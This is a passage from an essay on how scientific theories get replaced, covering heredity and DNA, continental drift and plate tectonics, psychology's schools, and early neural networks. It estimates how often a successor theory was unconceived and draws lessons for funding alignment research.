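Many biologists suspected that traces of protein in Avery's samples caused the effect. In 1946 McCarty and Avery showed that an enzyme known to destroy DNA, but not protein, stopped it. Researchers also purified the samples further, to no more than 0.02 percent protein, and the samples still worked. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used radioactive labels to follow the DNA and protein of a virus that infects bacteria and found that the virus injects its DNA and leaves its protein outside. A few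 critics remained unconvinced, and one suggested in 1954 that protein carries heredity and DNA merely protects it. Mazia had switched to the DNA theory by 1952, but he warned that biologists knew too little about the cell nucleus even to list the alternatives.

James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix in 1953, after three failed models of DNA's structure. A Bayesian reconstruction of those attempts estimates how probable each model should have seemed to them. It assigns each piece of evidence one of five probabilities based on the scientists' recorded comments, from 0.3 ("strongly inconsistent" with the model) to 0.7 ("strongly consistent") in steps of 0.1. It then multiplies these probabilities as if the pieces of evidence were independent. The first model starts at 0.5, and each later one starts from the final probability of an earlier attempt.

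| Model | Starting probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick's triple helix | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's triple helix | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Watson's double helix, each base paired with its own kind | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Watson and Crick's final double helix | 0.32 | 0.97 |

In the last model, Watson paired the base adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine. This pairing fit five pieces of evidence that had counted against the previous model, including the measured proportions of the bases and the spacing in X-ray pictures. Each piece favours the new model by 0.7 to 0.3. Multiplied together, these ratios make the evidence about 69 times as probable under the new model as under the old one.

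The final figure of 0.97 is less secure than it looks. The scale is arbitrary, and the five improvements were hardly independent, since one change of pairing produced them all. The calculation also compares the double helix only with Watson's previous model, with no catch-all hypothesis for other structures. Suppose we split the other 0.68 of starting probability equally between that model and a catch-all, and give the catch-all a neutral 0.5 on each piece of evidence. The double helix then ends at 0.88 and the catch-all at 0.10. That is still a large jump, but Watson and Crick would have had reason to keep checking, and only later experiments removed the remaining doubt.

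### Why the later theories lasted

After about 1915, geneticists still revised their theories a great deal but discarded much less than before. Novick and Scholl attribute this to a standard of evidence that biologists had long professed and could now meet. Before accepting a proposed cause, biologists wanted evidence that it existed and could produce the effect, beyond the fact that it would explain the effect if it were real. Darwin had no such evidence for gemmules, but Bridges had it for chromosomes and Avery's group had it for DNA.

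The protein theory is a useful test of this explanation because it was rejected after 1915. Morgan said in his 1934 Nobel lecture that geneticists had located genes on chromosomes but did not know what genes were made of. Nobody had direct evidence for the part of genetics that later failed. Molecular biologists kept Mendel's factors and their places on the chromosomes, and added the chemistry. More recent work has shown that chemical marks on DNA also affect some inheritance. This challenges the claim that DNA is the only basis of heredity, but does not cast doubt on DNA's role.

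Novick and Scholl offer this as a reply to Stanford. If biologists never accepted pangenesis, its failure doesn't show that they were too ready to believe the best theory they had. But Lewes and Delpino, who saw that pangenesis was badly supported, didn't have the right theory to replace it.

### Counting the replacements

Four changes in this history are plausible cases of one leading theory replacing another. The table classifies each successor twice, as a broad approach and as a worked-out theory.

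| Replacement | Broad approach | Worked-out theory |
|---|---|---|
| Pangenesis gives way to continuity of the germ-plasm | Known rival (doubtful) | Known rival (doubtful) |
| Weismann's break-up of the germ-plasm gives way to a full set of genes in most cells | Known rival | Unconceived |
| The biometricians' ancestral shares give way to Mendel's factors | Known rival | Known rival |
| Protein genes give way to DNA | Known rival (doubtful) | Unconceived |

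Pangenesis is a doubtful case because nobody had published Galton's alternative when Darwin's theory appeared, and because pangenesis may never have led the field. Stanford would count Galton's alternative as unconceived, since he asks what Darwin himself could think of. DNA is a doubtful case at the level of broad approaches because Oskar Hertwig and others had proposed in the 1880s that "nuclein" carries heredity, but nuclein was a crude extract containing both nucleic acid and protein. The table omits the chromosome theory because it gave Mendel's factors a location without replacing them. It also omits Galton's stirp and the failed models of DNA because they never led the field.

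For broad approaches, none of the four successors was unconceived. With a flat prior, that puts the probability that a successor is unconceived at 1/6, or about 0.17. If both doubtful cases were counted as unconceived, the estimate would be 0.50. For worked-out theories, two of the four were unconceived, which gives 0.50, or 0.67 if pangenesis also counts. Four linked replacements in a single field are weak evidence for any of these figures.

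Mendel's paper was in print two years before pangenesis, but hardly anyone used his theory for more than thirty years. This gives alignment funders a reason to pay some people to reread neglected proposals as well as to look for new ones.

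## Continental drift and plate tectonics

Unlike Mendel's theory, continental drift (the idea that continents move across the Earth's surface over geological time) got plenty of attention. Geologists argued about it throughout the 1920s and most rejected it, but in the 1960s nearly all of them accepted it within a few years. They now explain drift by plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that move a few centimetres a year and carry the continents with them.

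### The shrinking Earth

Most nineteenth-century theories of how mountains form relied on contraction. Geologists believed the Earth had begun hot and had been cooling ever since. Most materials shrink as they cool, so the Earth should have shrunk too.

In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes two versions of the theory that the Earth was contracting. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess compared the Earth to a drying apple whose skin wrinkles. He thought parts of the crust had collapsed to form ocean floors, and that later collapses could turn land into sea and sea into land. This explained why marine deposits are found on land, and why India, Africa and South America have similar fossils, since the land that once joined them could have sunk. In North America, James Dwight Dana held that continents and oceans had stayed in the same places since the crust solidified. He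 thought contraction put the most pressure on the boundaries between them, which explained why so many mountain ranges run along coasts.

Three findings discredited the contraction theory in the early twentieth century. Geologists who mapped the Alps and the Appalachians found that folding had shortened the rock layers by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could plausibly explain. Geodesists, who measure the Earth's shape and gravity, found that a shortage of mass beneath a mountain range balances the range's extra mass. Mountains therefore float on denser material, much as icebergs float on water. Because of this balance, called isostasy, a continent could not sink and become an ocean floor. Physicists also discovered that radioactive elements produce heat inside the Earth, which removed the reason for assuming it had been steadily cooling.

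### Wegener's proposal

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, noticed how well the coasts of Africa and South America fit together when his roommate got a new atlas for Christmas in 1910. *100 years of mobilism* (Jacoby 2012) quotes a letter from the following year in which Wegener set out his reasoning. Fossils showed that land had once connected the two continents. Either a continent between them had sunk, or a rift had opened and widened. Isostasy ruled out sinking, so he chose the rift. He presented the idea to a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt in January 1912. Stanford distrusts this kind of reasoning by elimination, but in this case it led to the right answer.

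Wegener had other evidence. A distinctive sequence of rock layers in South Africa closely matches one in Brazil. Fossils on the two continents have much in common up to a certain age and much less after it. He was also impressed by the traces that glaciers left in South Africa, South America, India and Australia roughly 300 million years ago. If the continents had been where they are now, ice would have covered a large part of the southern hemisphere while the north was tropical. Wegener's reconstruction joined the continents around the southern tip of Africa and put the South Pole there, which reduced the ice to a polar cap of reasonable size.

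Wegener's mechanism was much weaker. He thought tidal forces and a slight force away from the poles, caused by the Earth's rotation, pushed the continents through the ocean floor. Critics showed that both forces were far too small. He also dated the final separation of Europe from North America much too recently. Surveyors could have settled the matter by measuring whether the continents were still moving, but Jacoby notes that their methods in the 1930s were not accurate enough.

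### Why American geologists rejected it

Oreskes argues that geologists did not reject drift for lack of a mechanism, because they had several to choose from. Reginald Daly of Harvard suggested that continents slide downhill over a glassy layer. John Joly, an Irish geologist, thought that heat from radioactivity melts the layer beneath continents from time to time, so that even weak forces can move them. Textbooks still often say that geologists rejected drift because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. Lumen Learning's *Developing the Theory*, a course text, gives this reason along with a lack of detailed evidence.

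In the late 1920s the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that this heat drives slow convection currents in the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. The currents rise under mid-ocean ridges, sink at ocean trenches and drag the continents between the two. Some geophysicists objected that earthquake waves travel through the mantle as they would through a solid. Holmes replied that rock can be rigid under a sudden stress and still flow under a slow one. Many geologists thought he had found the cause of drift, but American opposition didn't soften. Mantle convection is still the accepted explanation in outline.

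Oreskes attributes the opposition to American geologists' existing commitments. They believed in weighing several hypotheses against the observations, and Wegener seemed to have picked his theory first and looked for evidence afterwards. Two American geodesists, John Hayford and William Bowie, had predicted the effects of isostasy across the United States very precisely by assuming that the crust varies in density but not in the depth at which its weight balances out. Drift would have squeezed the crust and made it thicker in some places, contradicting this assumption. Geologists also interpreted the past by the present, for instance by inferring an ancient climate from the animals that had lived in it. They worried that such inferences would be unreliable if the arrangement of land and sea had once been different.

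NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists worked on the Southern Hemisphere, where the best evidence for drift was, so the theory addressed problems they weren't studying.

The fossils still needed an explanation. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents and later subsided. The only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain, but American geologists widely accepted the idea.

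*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, a review essay, reports an argument by Rachel Laudan that supports Oreskes. Like continental drift, isostasy conflicted with the belief that the Earth's interior is solid, yet geologists accepted it because the evidence was overwhelming. They later accepted plate tectonics before anyone had established what moves the plates. So a missing mechanism alone can't explain why they rejected drift. It may still have contributed, since a theory needs a plausible cause more when its evidence is weak. In a 1988 paper, Oreskes stressed that Wegener's evidence consisted of similarities in rocks and fossils, which observers could judge differently.

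### The evidence that changed their minds

The first new evidence came from magnetism. As lava cools, it becomes weakly magnetized in the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, so old lava shows where the magnetic pole was, relative to the rock, when it formed. In the 1950s Patrick Blackett's group in London concluded from such measurements that India had moved 7,000 kilometres north in 80 million years. That is about 9 centimetres a year, within the range geologists now accept for plates.

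Keith Runcorn's group at first thought that the pole had moved and the continents had not. They used European and North American rocks to plot two separate paths of the pole's position over time. If only the pole had moved, the paths should have coincided. Instead, they were consistently apart, and closing the Atlantic removed the gap. Runcorn changed his mind, but most geologists did not. Few of them understood the method, which relied on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field and could determine a rock's former latitude but not its longitude.

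Meanwhile, oceanographers were mapping the seafloor with echo sounders. In 1952 Marie Tharp, of the Lamont observatory in New York, drafted maps of the mid-Atlantic floor from six years of soundings (Crow, *faultlines in geology*). The Mid-Atlantic Ridge turned out to be part of a system of ridges some 60,000 kilometres long, with frequent earthquakes and unusual heat flow. Oceanographers also found no seafloor sediment older than about 100 million years, which was odd if the oceans were permanent.

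In 1960, Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that hot mantle rises at the ridges and forms new seafloor, which moves away on both sides and eventually descends at the trenches. Continents ride along passively, so they don't have to plough through anything. Hess thought the new crust was altered mantle rock. Robert Dietz, who named the process seafloor spreading, proposed that it was erupted lava, and he turned out to be right.

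Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews saw how to test it. They published their idea in 1963, after two journals had rejected the same idea from a Canadian, Lawrence Morley. It combines spreading with the fact that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time:

1. Lava erupts at a ridge, cools and takes on the direction of the field.
2. Spreading splits this strip of new rock and carries half of it away on each side.
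3. The field reverses, and the next strip takes on the opposite direction.
4. After many reversals, the seafloor has parallel stripes of alternating magnetization, and the stripes on one side of the ridge mirror those on the other.

The width of each stripe depends on how much time passed between reversals of the field. If the seafloor moves away from the ridge at 3 centimetres a year, a million years without a reversal produces a stripe 30 kilometres wide on each side.

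Walter Pitman of Lamont found this symmetry in a magnetic profile that the ship *Eltanin* had recorded across the Pacific-Antarctic Ridge. Geophysicists saw the profile at a meeting in April 1966. A colleague of Pitman's had reportedly said that it was too perfect and that electrical currents in the mantle must have caused it. But the stripes also matched the dates of reversals that researchers had worked out by two unrelated methods, and currents would not explain that match.

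A second test concerned the fractures that cut across the ridges. Suppose we look across a fracture and see that the ridge continues on the far side, but some distance to the right. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist J. Tuzo Wilson pointed out that if the seafloor is spreading, then between the two ends of the ridge our side is moving right, away from our piece of ridge, and the far side is moving left, away from the other piece. This is the opposite of the obvious explanation, that the far side has slid to the right. Wilson called such a fracture a transform fault. Lynn Sykes checked the prediction against earthquake records, which show the direction the ground moved, and reported in November 1966 that Wilson was right.

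In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and independently Jason Morgan, turned these results into a theory of plates. Euler had proved that any movement of a rigid piece of shell over a sphere is a rotation about some axis. Once we know the axis and speed of rotation between two plates, we can calculate their relative motion at every point along their boundary, without knowing what drives them. Xavier Le Pichon, another participant, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that he and his colleagues adopted the theory because it accounted so efficiently for their measurements.

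Opinion among American scientists turned in favor of continental drift in the winter of 1966, according to the geologist Ursula Marvin. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reprints a report from April 1967 that geologists had split into those who found the evidence "formidable" and those who wanted more. Drilling provided more evidence from 1968. According to the European Geosciences Union, the ship *Glomar Challenger* had drilled 17 holes at 10 sites along the Mid-Atlantic Ridge by the end of its third voyage, and the results supported seafloor spreading. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences, though a few geologists still rejected it.

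### The right idea at a low probability

A geologist who listed the available theories in 1925 would have included drift. The list was complete on the broad question of whether continents move, but geologists gave drift too low a probability.

Evidence alone can correct such a mistake. Suppose a geologist gives drift a 5 percent probability, and two independent results are each 20 times as likely under drift as under fixed continents. The first result raises the probability of drift to 51 percent, and the second raises it to 95 percent. If nobody had thought of drift, the same results would have puzzled geologists without pointing them to an answer. A field that hasn't thought of the right hypothesis needs new ideas as well as better tests.

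Whether 5 percent would have been unreasonable in 1925 is less clear. Wegener proposed the wrong forces, and much of his evidence depended on the observer. But the theory's opponents had to believe in vanished strips of land for which they had no independent evidence, so they seem to have held drift to a higher standard than their own view. The sociologist J. A. Stewart compared geologists' attitudes to drift up to the 1950s with their careers. Those who had published more were more hostile to it, while those who knew the Southern Hemisphere or had trained outside geology were more favourable. Stewart thinks that established geologists were protecting the work they had put into the old theory. But they may just have known more objections to the new one, and he admits that his data are consistent with other explanations.

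Even the stripes did not rule out the rival theory, held by Bruce Heezen and Samuel Carey, that the Earth was expanding. Expansion would also create new seafloor at the ridges and produce symmetrical stripes. The historian Homer LeGrand thinks their theory lost partly because its supporters were few and inactive at the crucial time. A result can be 20 times as probable under drift as under fixed continents and still not change the relative probability of two versions of drift.

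### How finely to describe the theory

Whether this case counts as a known-rival replacement depends on which theory we say replaced the theory of fixed continents. The table uses 1925 as the date for judging which rivals were known.

| Description of the successor | First proposal | Status in 1925 |
|---|---|---|
| Continents move sideways | Wegener, 1912, with earlier hints | Known rival |
| New seafloor forms at ridges and spreads | Wegener, 1912, briefly; Hess, 1960 | Doubtful |
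| Rigid plates rotate over a sphere | McKenzie and Parker, and Morgan, 1967–68 | Unconceived |

The doubtful entry comes from a passage that geologists long overlooked. Wegener wrote in 1912 that the Mid-Atlantic Ridge might be where the floor of the Atlantic keeps tearing open and hot material rises to fill the gap. Krill's *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011) translates this and a related passage in which Wegener suggests that the ocean is deeper where its floor is older and cooler. Krill also notes that the English geologist Osmond Fisher had described convection currents under the crust in 1889. But Wegener dropped the spreading idea from his 1915 book, where continents float through denser material like rafts, and never returned to it. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) speculates that he might have worked out seafloor spreading if he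 had not died in 1930. That seems to give him too much credit, since he had already considered the idea and abandoned it. He had published it, though, so anyone who read the 1912 paper could have developed it.

Rigid plates are a clearer case. McKenzie argues that rigidity separates plate tectonics from earlier theories. The fit of the Atlantic coasts was a clue, because the edges would no longer match if the continents had deformed as they moved. He says nobody in the drift debate recognized this, and he blames a lack of data from the oceans, where earthquakes and magnetic stripes clearly mark out the plates, rather than a lack of imagination. He may well be right, but whatever the reason, the worked-out theory was not on the list.

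Robert Muir Wood, a historian of the subject, denies that drift was even an ancestor of plate tectonics. He traces the later theory to seismology, the geometry of spheres and an older school that believed in a molten Earth. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* replies that Hess, Wilson and Vine all used drift as a guide in their work. This is a good reason to count the broad idea of drift as a predecessor, and not just a resemblance noticed afterwards.

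The choice has a large effect on the estimate. If we add geology to the four cases from heredity, none of the five successors was unconceived as a broad approach, and three of the five were unconceived as worked-out theories. With a flat prior, the probability that a successor is unconceived is then 1/7, or 0.14, at the first level and 4/7, or 0.57, at the second. (Contraction doesn't get an entry of its own, because its collapse left geologists without an agreed successor.)

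Which figure to use depends on the purpose. In 1925, a funder deciding whether to support research on moving continents needed only the broad idea that continents move. An engineer who wanted to know how fast two sides of a fault would move needed plate tectonics. An alignment funder choosing among research programmes is more like the 1925 funder, and a developer who wants a theory to show that a particular system is safe is more like the engineer.

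### Did geology have a paradigm?

Wilson and several other geologists described the events of the 1960s as a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Anthony Hallam argued that the old paradigm was the belief that continents do not move. American geology between the wars fits this description fairly well. The geologist R. T. Chamberlin complained in 1928 that accepting Wegener's theory would mean forgetting seventy years of learning and starting again. Krill shows that leading textbooks kept teaching that continents were fixed. Proposing vanished strips of land also looks like what Kuhn thought normal scientists do with an anomaly.

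The historian Henry Frankel instead finds several research programmes competing at once, with some geologists committed to contraction, some to permanent continents and some to drift. Critics reply that contraction and permanence didn't conflict, since Dana had believed in both. But Wilson himself was working on contraction, expansion and convection at the same time in the late 1950s, which would be strange under a settled paradigm.

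Each description seems right about a different part of the field. Geologists agreed on how to map rock layers and date them by their fossils, and those methods survived the 1960s. But they had no shared achievement that explained what moves the crust, and after the contraction theory failed, most American geologists were united mainly by the belief that continents stay fixed. On what moves the crust, geology was closer to a preparadigmatic field than its confident textbooks suggested. Alignment also lacks a shared achievement, but no single view dominates it the way belief in fixed continents dominated American geology, so its researchers may be less likely to dismiss a good rival theory for forty years.

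## Psychology, where theories fade more often than they fall

Psychologists have never agreed on what their science should study, and their disagreements helped give Kuhn the idea of a paradigm. According to *A new perspective on trends in psychology* (Zagaria and Lombardi, 2024), Kuhn noticed during a stay at a research centre for the behavioural sciences that psychologists and sociologists argued about fundamentals in a way that astronomers and physicists normally do not.

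### The usual story

The usual history of psychology has five schools. Structuralists, led in America by Edward Titchener, tried to break conscious experience into its basic elements by having trained observers examine their own minds. Functionalists such as William James asked what mental processes are for and how they help people adapt to their surroundings. Behaviourists held that psychology should study only observable behaviour. Cognitive psychologists returned to the mind and studied how it takes in, stores and uses information. Neuroscientists explain thought and behaviour by what happens in the brain and nervous system.

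In this history, each school defeats the one before it. John Watson published a behaviourist manifesto in 1913, and behaviourism supposedly dominated American psychology until the 1950s. In the "cognitive revolution" that followed, psychologists borrowed ideas from linguistics and computing, including early AI programs that solved problems by manipulating symbols.

There was also evidence against behaviourism. Many behaviourists had assumed that animals learn to connect any signal with any outcome in much the same way. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling reported that rats readily learn to avoid a taste that comes before nausea, but hardly learn to avoid a light and a noise that come before it. When the researchers used electric shocks instead of nausea, rats learned to avoid the light and noise but not the taste.

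### Counting keywords

In 1999 Richard Robins, Samuel Gosling and Kenneth Craik tried to measure the prominence of behaviourism, cognitive psychology, neuroscience and psychoanalysis, the tradition that Sigmund Freud founded. They used three measures:

1. The share of articles in four leading general journals that contained a school's keywords, from 1950 to 1997. The keywords included "conditioning" for behaviourism and any word beginning with "cognit" for cognitive psychology.
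2. The share of psychology dissertations with the same keywords, from 1967 to 1994.
3. The number of times the four general journals cited four specialist journals from each school, from 1977 to 1996.

The results mostly match the usual account. Cognitive psychology overtook behaviourism in the 1970s. Its share of articles in the general journals rose from about 3 percent in the early 1950s to nearly 18 percent in the mid-1990s. Psychoanalysis hardly appeared. Neuroscience grew only a little, which surprised many psychologists.

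The sociologist Joseph Spear objected to all three measures in *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties?* (2007). He doubted that four general journals can represent a field as divided as psychology, especially since one of them consists of invited essays. Robins and his colleagues had also reported citations as raw numbers. The general journals' citations of the cognitive journals peaked in 1995 at 344 out of 16,727, or about 2 percent. A single social psychology journal received more. The cognitive share of dissertations stopped rising after about 1973.

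Spear also thought the neuroscience keywords were too narrow, because they covered only words beginning with "neurosci" or "neuropsy". He searched all the peer-reviewed journals in the same database for any word beginning with "neuro", except "neurosis" and related words. By 2005, 13.2 percent of articles had the cognitive keyword and 11.9 percent had the neuroscience one. A search of 58 core psychology journals gave similar figures, so the result doesn't depend on journals outside the core of the field.

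His search also showed that behaviourist keywords became more common from 1950 until about 1970, when behaviourism was supposedly in decline. Robins and his colleagues had the same pattern in their data but did not mention it.

Zagaria and Lombardi extended the search to 2020, starting in 1979 and using about ten terms for each school. Across all peer-reviewed journals, neuroscience was the largest of the four schools for most of the period. Its share rose from about 10 percent in 1979 to 25 percent around 2009, stayed there until 2015 and fell to 20 percent by 2020. Cognitive psychology grew from 10 to 20 percent and caught up with neuroscience. Behaviourism fell from 10 percent to almost nothing. In papers not in English, however, psychoanalysis doubled its share to about 20 percent by 2000 and still had about 15 percent in 2020.

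Neuroscience's lead is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the search counted any article with "brain" in its title, abstract or keywords as neuroscience. Zagaria and Lombardi admit that using such a word doesn't prove an article is committed to any theory. Their broader search terms probably explain much of the gap between their figures and Spear's. But in both searches, neuroscience and cognitive psychology grew together, and a growing number of articles belonged to both. Even combined, the two schools accounted for less than 40 percent of articles.

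### Counting citations

*The Rise and Fall of Behaviorism* (Braat, Engelen and colleagues, 2020), a study from Tilburg University, used citations instead of keywords to group the authors cited in 119,278 papers from 1920 to 1970. If many papers cite both Watson and B. F. Skinner, psychologists presumably see their work as similar. A computer program sorts authors into clusters by how often papers cite them together.

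Behaviourists were not the largest cluster in any decade, and never made up more than 28 percent of the most-cited authors. The largest cluster consisted mainly of psychologists who measured intelligence and personality. In the 1920s, when Watson's revolution should have been well under way, the most-cited author was Titchener, a structuralist. Behaviourism didn't collapse after the Second World War. Its share of citations stayed at 27 or 28 percent from the 1940s to the 1960s, while the number of citations nearly quadrupled because the field was growing so fast.

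Citations measure only one kind of influence. Braat and colleagues also studied the words in titles and found that behaviourist vocabulary kept spreading until at least the 1950s. Behaviourists may have influenced how other psychologists designed and described their experiments without converting them. The textbooks could be right about this influence even if they are wrong that most psychologists were behaviourists.

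*A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues) then examined 332,498 articles from 1946 to 1990. The study made several maps for each five-year period, some with only the 200 or so most-cited authors and others with thousands. The ranges in the table come from the differences between these maps.

| Period | Behaviourists' share of citations | Cognitive psychologists' share of citations |
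|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21% | 0% |
| 1961–65 | 20–38% | 13–18% |
| 1971–75 | 19–25% | 16–26% |
| 1981–85 | 7–11% | 21–29% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

The top figure for behaviourists in 1961–65 is too high, because on the smallest map the program put early cognitive psychologists such as George Miller and Jerome Bruner in the behaviourist cluster. Even so, the two schools clearly flourished side by side for more than a decade. In that time cognitive psychology gained share mainly from intelligence testing and psychoanalysis. The psychoanalysts' share fell from 15–17 percent in the early 1960s to 5–6 percent ten years later. Behaviourism began its steep decline only in the late 1970s.

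Recruitment probably explains part of that decline, since a school that attracts fewer young researchers can shrink without any of its members changing their minds. In the early 1960s, leading authors in both schools had a median age of about 47. By the late 1960s, the leading cognitive psychologists were about eight years younger than the leading behaviourists. Behaviourism also lasted longer among less-cited authors, perhaps because so many of them had trained in it.

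The usual story is partly right. Cognitive psychologists became one of the main groups in the field within ten years of separating from the behaviourists, and they eventually took over as the leading school in the study of mind and behaviour. But the takeover was slower than a revolution, and behaviourism had never led psychology as a whole.

### Why psychological theories fade

Psychologists also work with many theories that are narrower than the schools. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl described what usually happens to such theories in "soft" psychology, which includes the study of personality, social behaviour and mental disorder. A new theory attracts enthusiasm, and researchers apply it to one topic after another. Then results come in that don't fit, and its supporters find excuses for them. Eventually psychologists lose interest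 and move on, without having refuted or confirmed the theory.

Meehl thought psychology was hard for many reasons, including the differences between people and the difficulty of dividing behaviour into natural units, but he put much of the blame on how psychologists test theories. They usually predict only that two groups will differ or that two traits will be correlated, then check whether the data rule out a difference or correlation of exactly zero. In soft psychology almost everything is at least slightly related to everything else, so a large enough study will nearly always rule out zero. A worthless theory that predicts only the direction of a relationship will therefore be right about half the time.

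A failed prediction doesn't settle much either. The test relies on other assumptions, for instance that a questionnaire measures anxiety, and a supporter of the theory can blame the failure on one of those.

Such tests provide little evidence for or against a theory. Suppose a theory has a 20 percent chance of being right. Its predictions succeed 50 percent of the time if it is worthless and only 70 percent of the time if it is right, because the measurements are poor. A single success would raise the theory's probability to 26 percent, and a single failure would instead lower it to 13 percent. Ten independent studies with seven successes, the average for a correct theory, would raise it only to 36 percent. Each success is 1.4 times as likely if the theory is right as if it is worthless, compared with 20 times for each result in the continental drift example.

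In *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (2021), Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argued that psychology's lack of good theories was as serious as the failure to reproduce findings, which had worried psychologists for the previous decade. They gave three causes for the lack of good theories.

The first cause is a shortage of robust phenomena, which are effects that researchers can detect reliably and by several methods. Theories have to explain these effects, so when there are few of them, many different theories will fit. The second is that psychologists often don't know whether their constructs, such as self-control or self-esteem, correspond to anything definite, or whether their questionnaires measure them. The last is that it's hard to establish what causes what. A researcher who wants to know whether low mood causes poor concentration would have to change mood and nothing else. But a sad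 film also changes what people are thinking about, and she can't easily tell which change affected their concentration.

Meehl based his claim on long experience rather than a count. McPhetres and colleagues (2021) came closest to a count when they looked for named theories in 2,225 articles published in *Psychological Science* between 2009 and 2019. They found 359 theories, most of which came up only once. About 15 percent of the articles explicitly claimed to test a prediction from a theory. These results fit Meehl's description, but they cover only one journal, and researchers may use a theory for years elsewhere even if it appears there only once. A proper test of his claim would follow a large sample of psychological theories from proposal to disappearance, and nobody seems to have done this.

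### Classifying the changes

The usual story contains four changes of school. The table sorts them by the kinds of turnover used for heredity and geology.

| Change | Kind of turnover | Successor as a broad approach | Successor as a worked-out theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuralism to functionalism | Fading | Not counted | Not counted |
| Functionalism to behaviourism | Fading | Not counted | Not counted |
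| Behaviourism to cognitive psychology | Replacement | Known rival | Unconceived (doubtful) |
| Cognitive psychology to neuroscience | None, since both grew | Not counted | Not counted |

Structuralism faded rather than losing to functionalism. James published his main book in 1890, eight years before Titchener named structuralism, and the two schools coexisted until Titchener's followers dwindled after his death in 1927. Nobody refuted the functionalists either, but they lost their separate identity as other psychologists took over their questions. One could argue that behaviourists beat structuralism by discrediting its reliance on self-observation. That would add another replacement by a known rival, because Russian physiologists had called for an objective psychology as early as the 1860s.

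The change from behaviourism to cognitive psychology is the only clear replacement. The study of mental processes, as a broad approach, was a known rival to behaviourism throughout. In the 1920s, the cluster of structuralists and Gestalt psychologists (who studied how people perceive whole patterns) was cited more than the behaviourists.

The worked-out theory is harder to classify. Cognitive psychologists took their idea of the mind as an information processor from computing and information theory, which mostly developed in the 1940s. If we judge by what psychologists knew in 1940, when behaviourism led according to the usual story, the successor was unconceived. But Engelen and colleagues found that behaviourism peaked around 1960. By then Miller had published his paper on the limits of short-term memory, and Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had published their theory of human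 problem solving, so the successor was a known rival. The table uses 1940 because we also judged the geologists' list well before their leading theory fell.

Psychology therefore adds one case to the five from heredity and geology. For broad approaches, all six successors had already been conceived, so with a flat prior the probability that a successor is unconceived falls slightly, from 0.14 to about 0.13. For worked-out theories, four of the six were unconceived, so the probability is about 0.63, or 0.50 if cognitive psychology counts as a known rival.

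### What fading does to the estimate

Counting schools that faded makes turnover look faster but provides little evidence about missing theories. Four changes of school in about a century would be a rate of 0.04 per year, or a 33 percent chance that the leading school changes within ten years. Counting only the one real replacement reduces the rate to 0.01 and the chance to about 10 percent. The higher figure might matter to a psychologist choosing a career, since a career can end when a school fades just as it can when a school is refuted.

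The estimate for broad approaches also depends on how we classify the two faded schools. Counting both as unconceived replacements would raise it from 0.13 to 0.30, while counting both as replacements by known rivals would lower it to 0.10. No evidence supports either choice, so the table omits both schools.

A faded theory may also still be right. If nobody refuted it, it should keep some probability and stay on the list of candidates, even when nobody works on it. That lowers the catch-all's probability a little. But tests as weak as the ones Meehl described barely change any theory's probability, so decades of research can leave the catch-all about where it started. Anyone counting the research programmes that alignment researchers have dropped would need to find out why they dropped each one, because losing funding or supporters is a different kind of evidence from failing a test.

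## Symbolic AI, neural networks and deep learning

Neural networks lost most of their funding and supporters around 1970, although nobody had shown that they couldn't work. Forty years later they became the dominant approach in AI. Symbolic AI, which had displaced them, started at about the same time as they did, so the history of the two is relevant to how often a field's next leading method is one it already knows about.

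### One task done both ways

Suppose a hospital wants a program that flags patients who may have an infection. In the symbolic approach, a programmer interviews doctors and writes rules such as "IF the patient has a fever AND the white cell count is high, THEN look for an infection". The program applies the rules to each patient and can list the ones it used. MYCIN, an early program that diagnosed blood infections, had about 600 rules.

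For a neural network, the programmer supplies records of past patients, each labelled with whether the patient had an infection. In the simplest network, each symptom has a number called a weight. The program adds up the weights of a patient's symptoms and flags the patient as infected if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the weight for fever starts at 0.4. The program doesn't flag a patient whose only symptom is a fever. If his record shows that he had an infection, the program raises the weight for fever, perhaps to 0.6. If it flags a healthy patient, it lowers the weights of her symptoms. After thousands of records, it may classify most patients correctly, though nobody has written a rule for diagnosing infections.

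### The perceptron and its critics

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neural network in 1943. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its own weights. According to *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, it had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. By then Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a program that proved theorems by manipulating symbols.

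Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured the symbolic approach, published a mathematical study of perceptrons in 1969. A staircase light illustrates their best-known result. The light has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up, and no choice of weights lets a perceptron control it correctly. Suppose a perceptron gives the switches weights a and b and turns the light on if the total weight of the switches that are up exceeds a threshold t. Either switch alone must turn the light on, so a and b must each be greater than t. With both switches down the total is zero and the light must stay off, so t can't be negative. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the light is also on when both switches are up, although it should be off.

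A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one switch is up and another detects that both are. The light comes on if the "at least one" unit is active and the "both" unit isn't.

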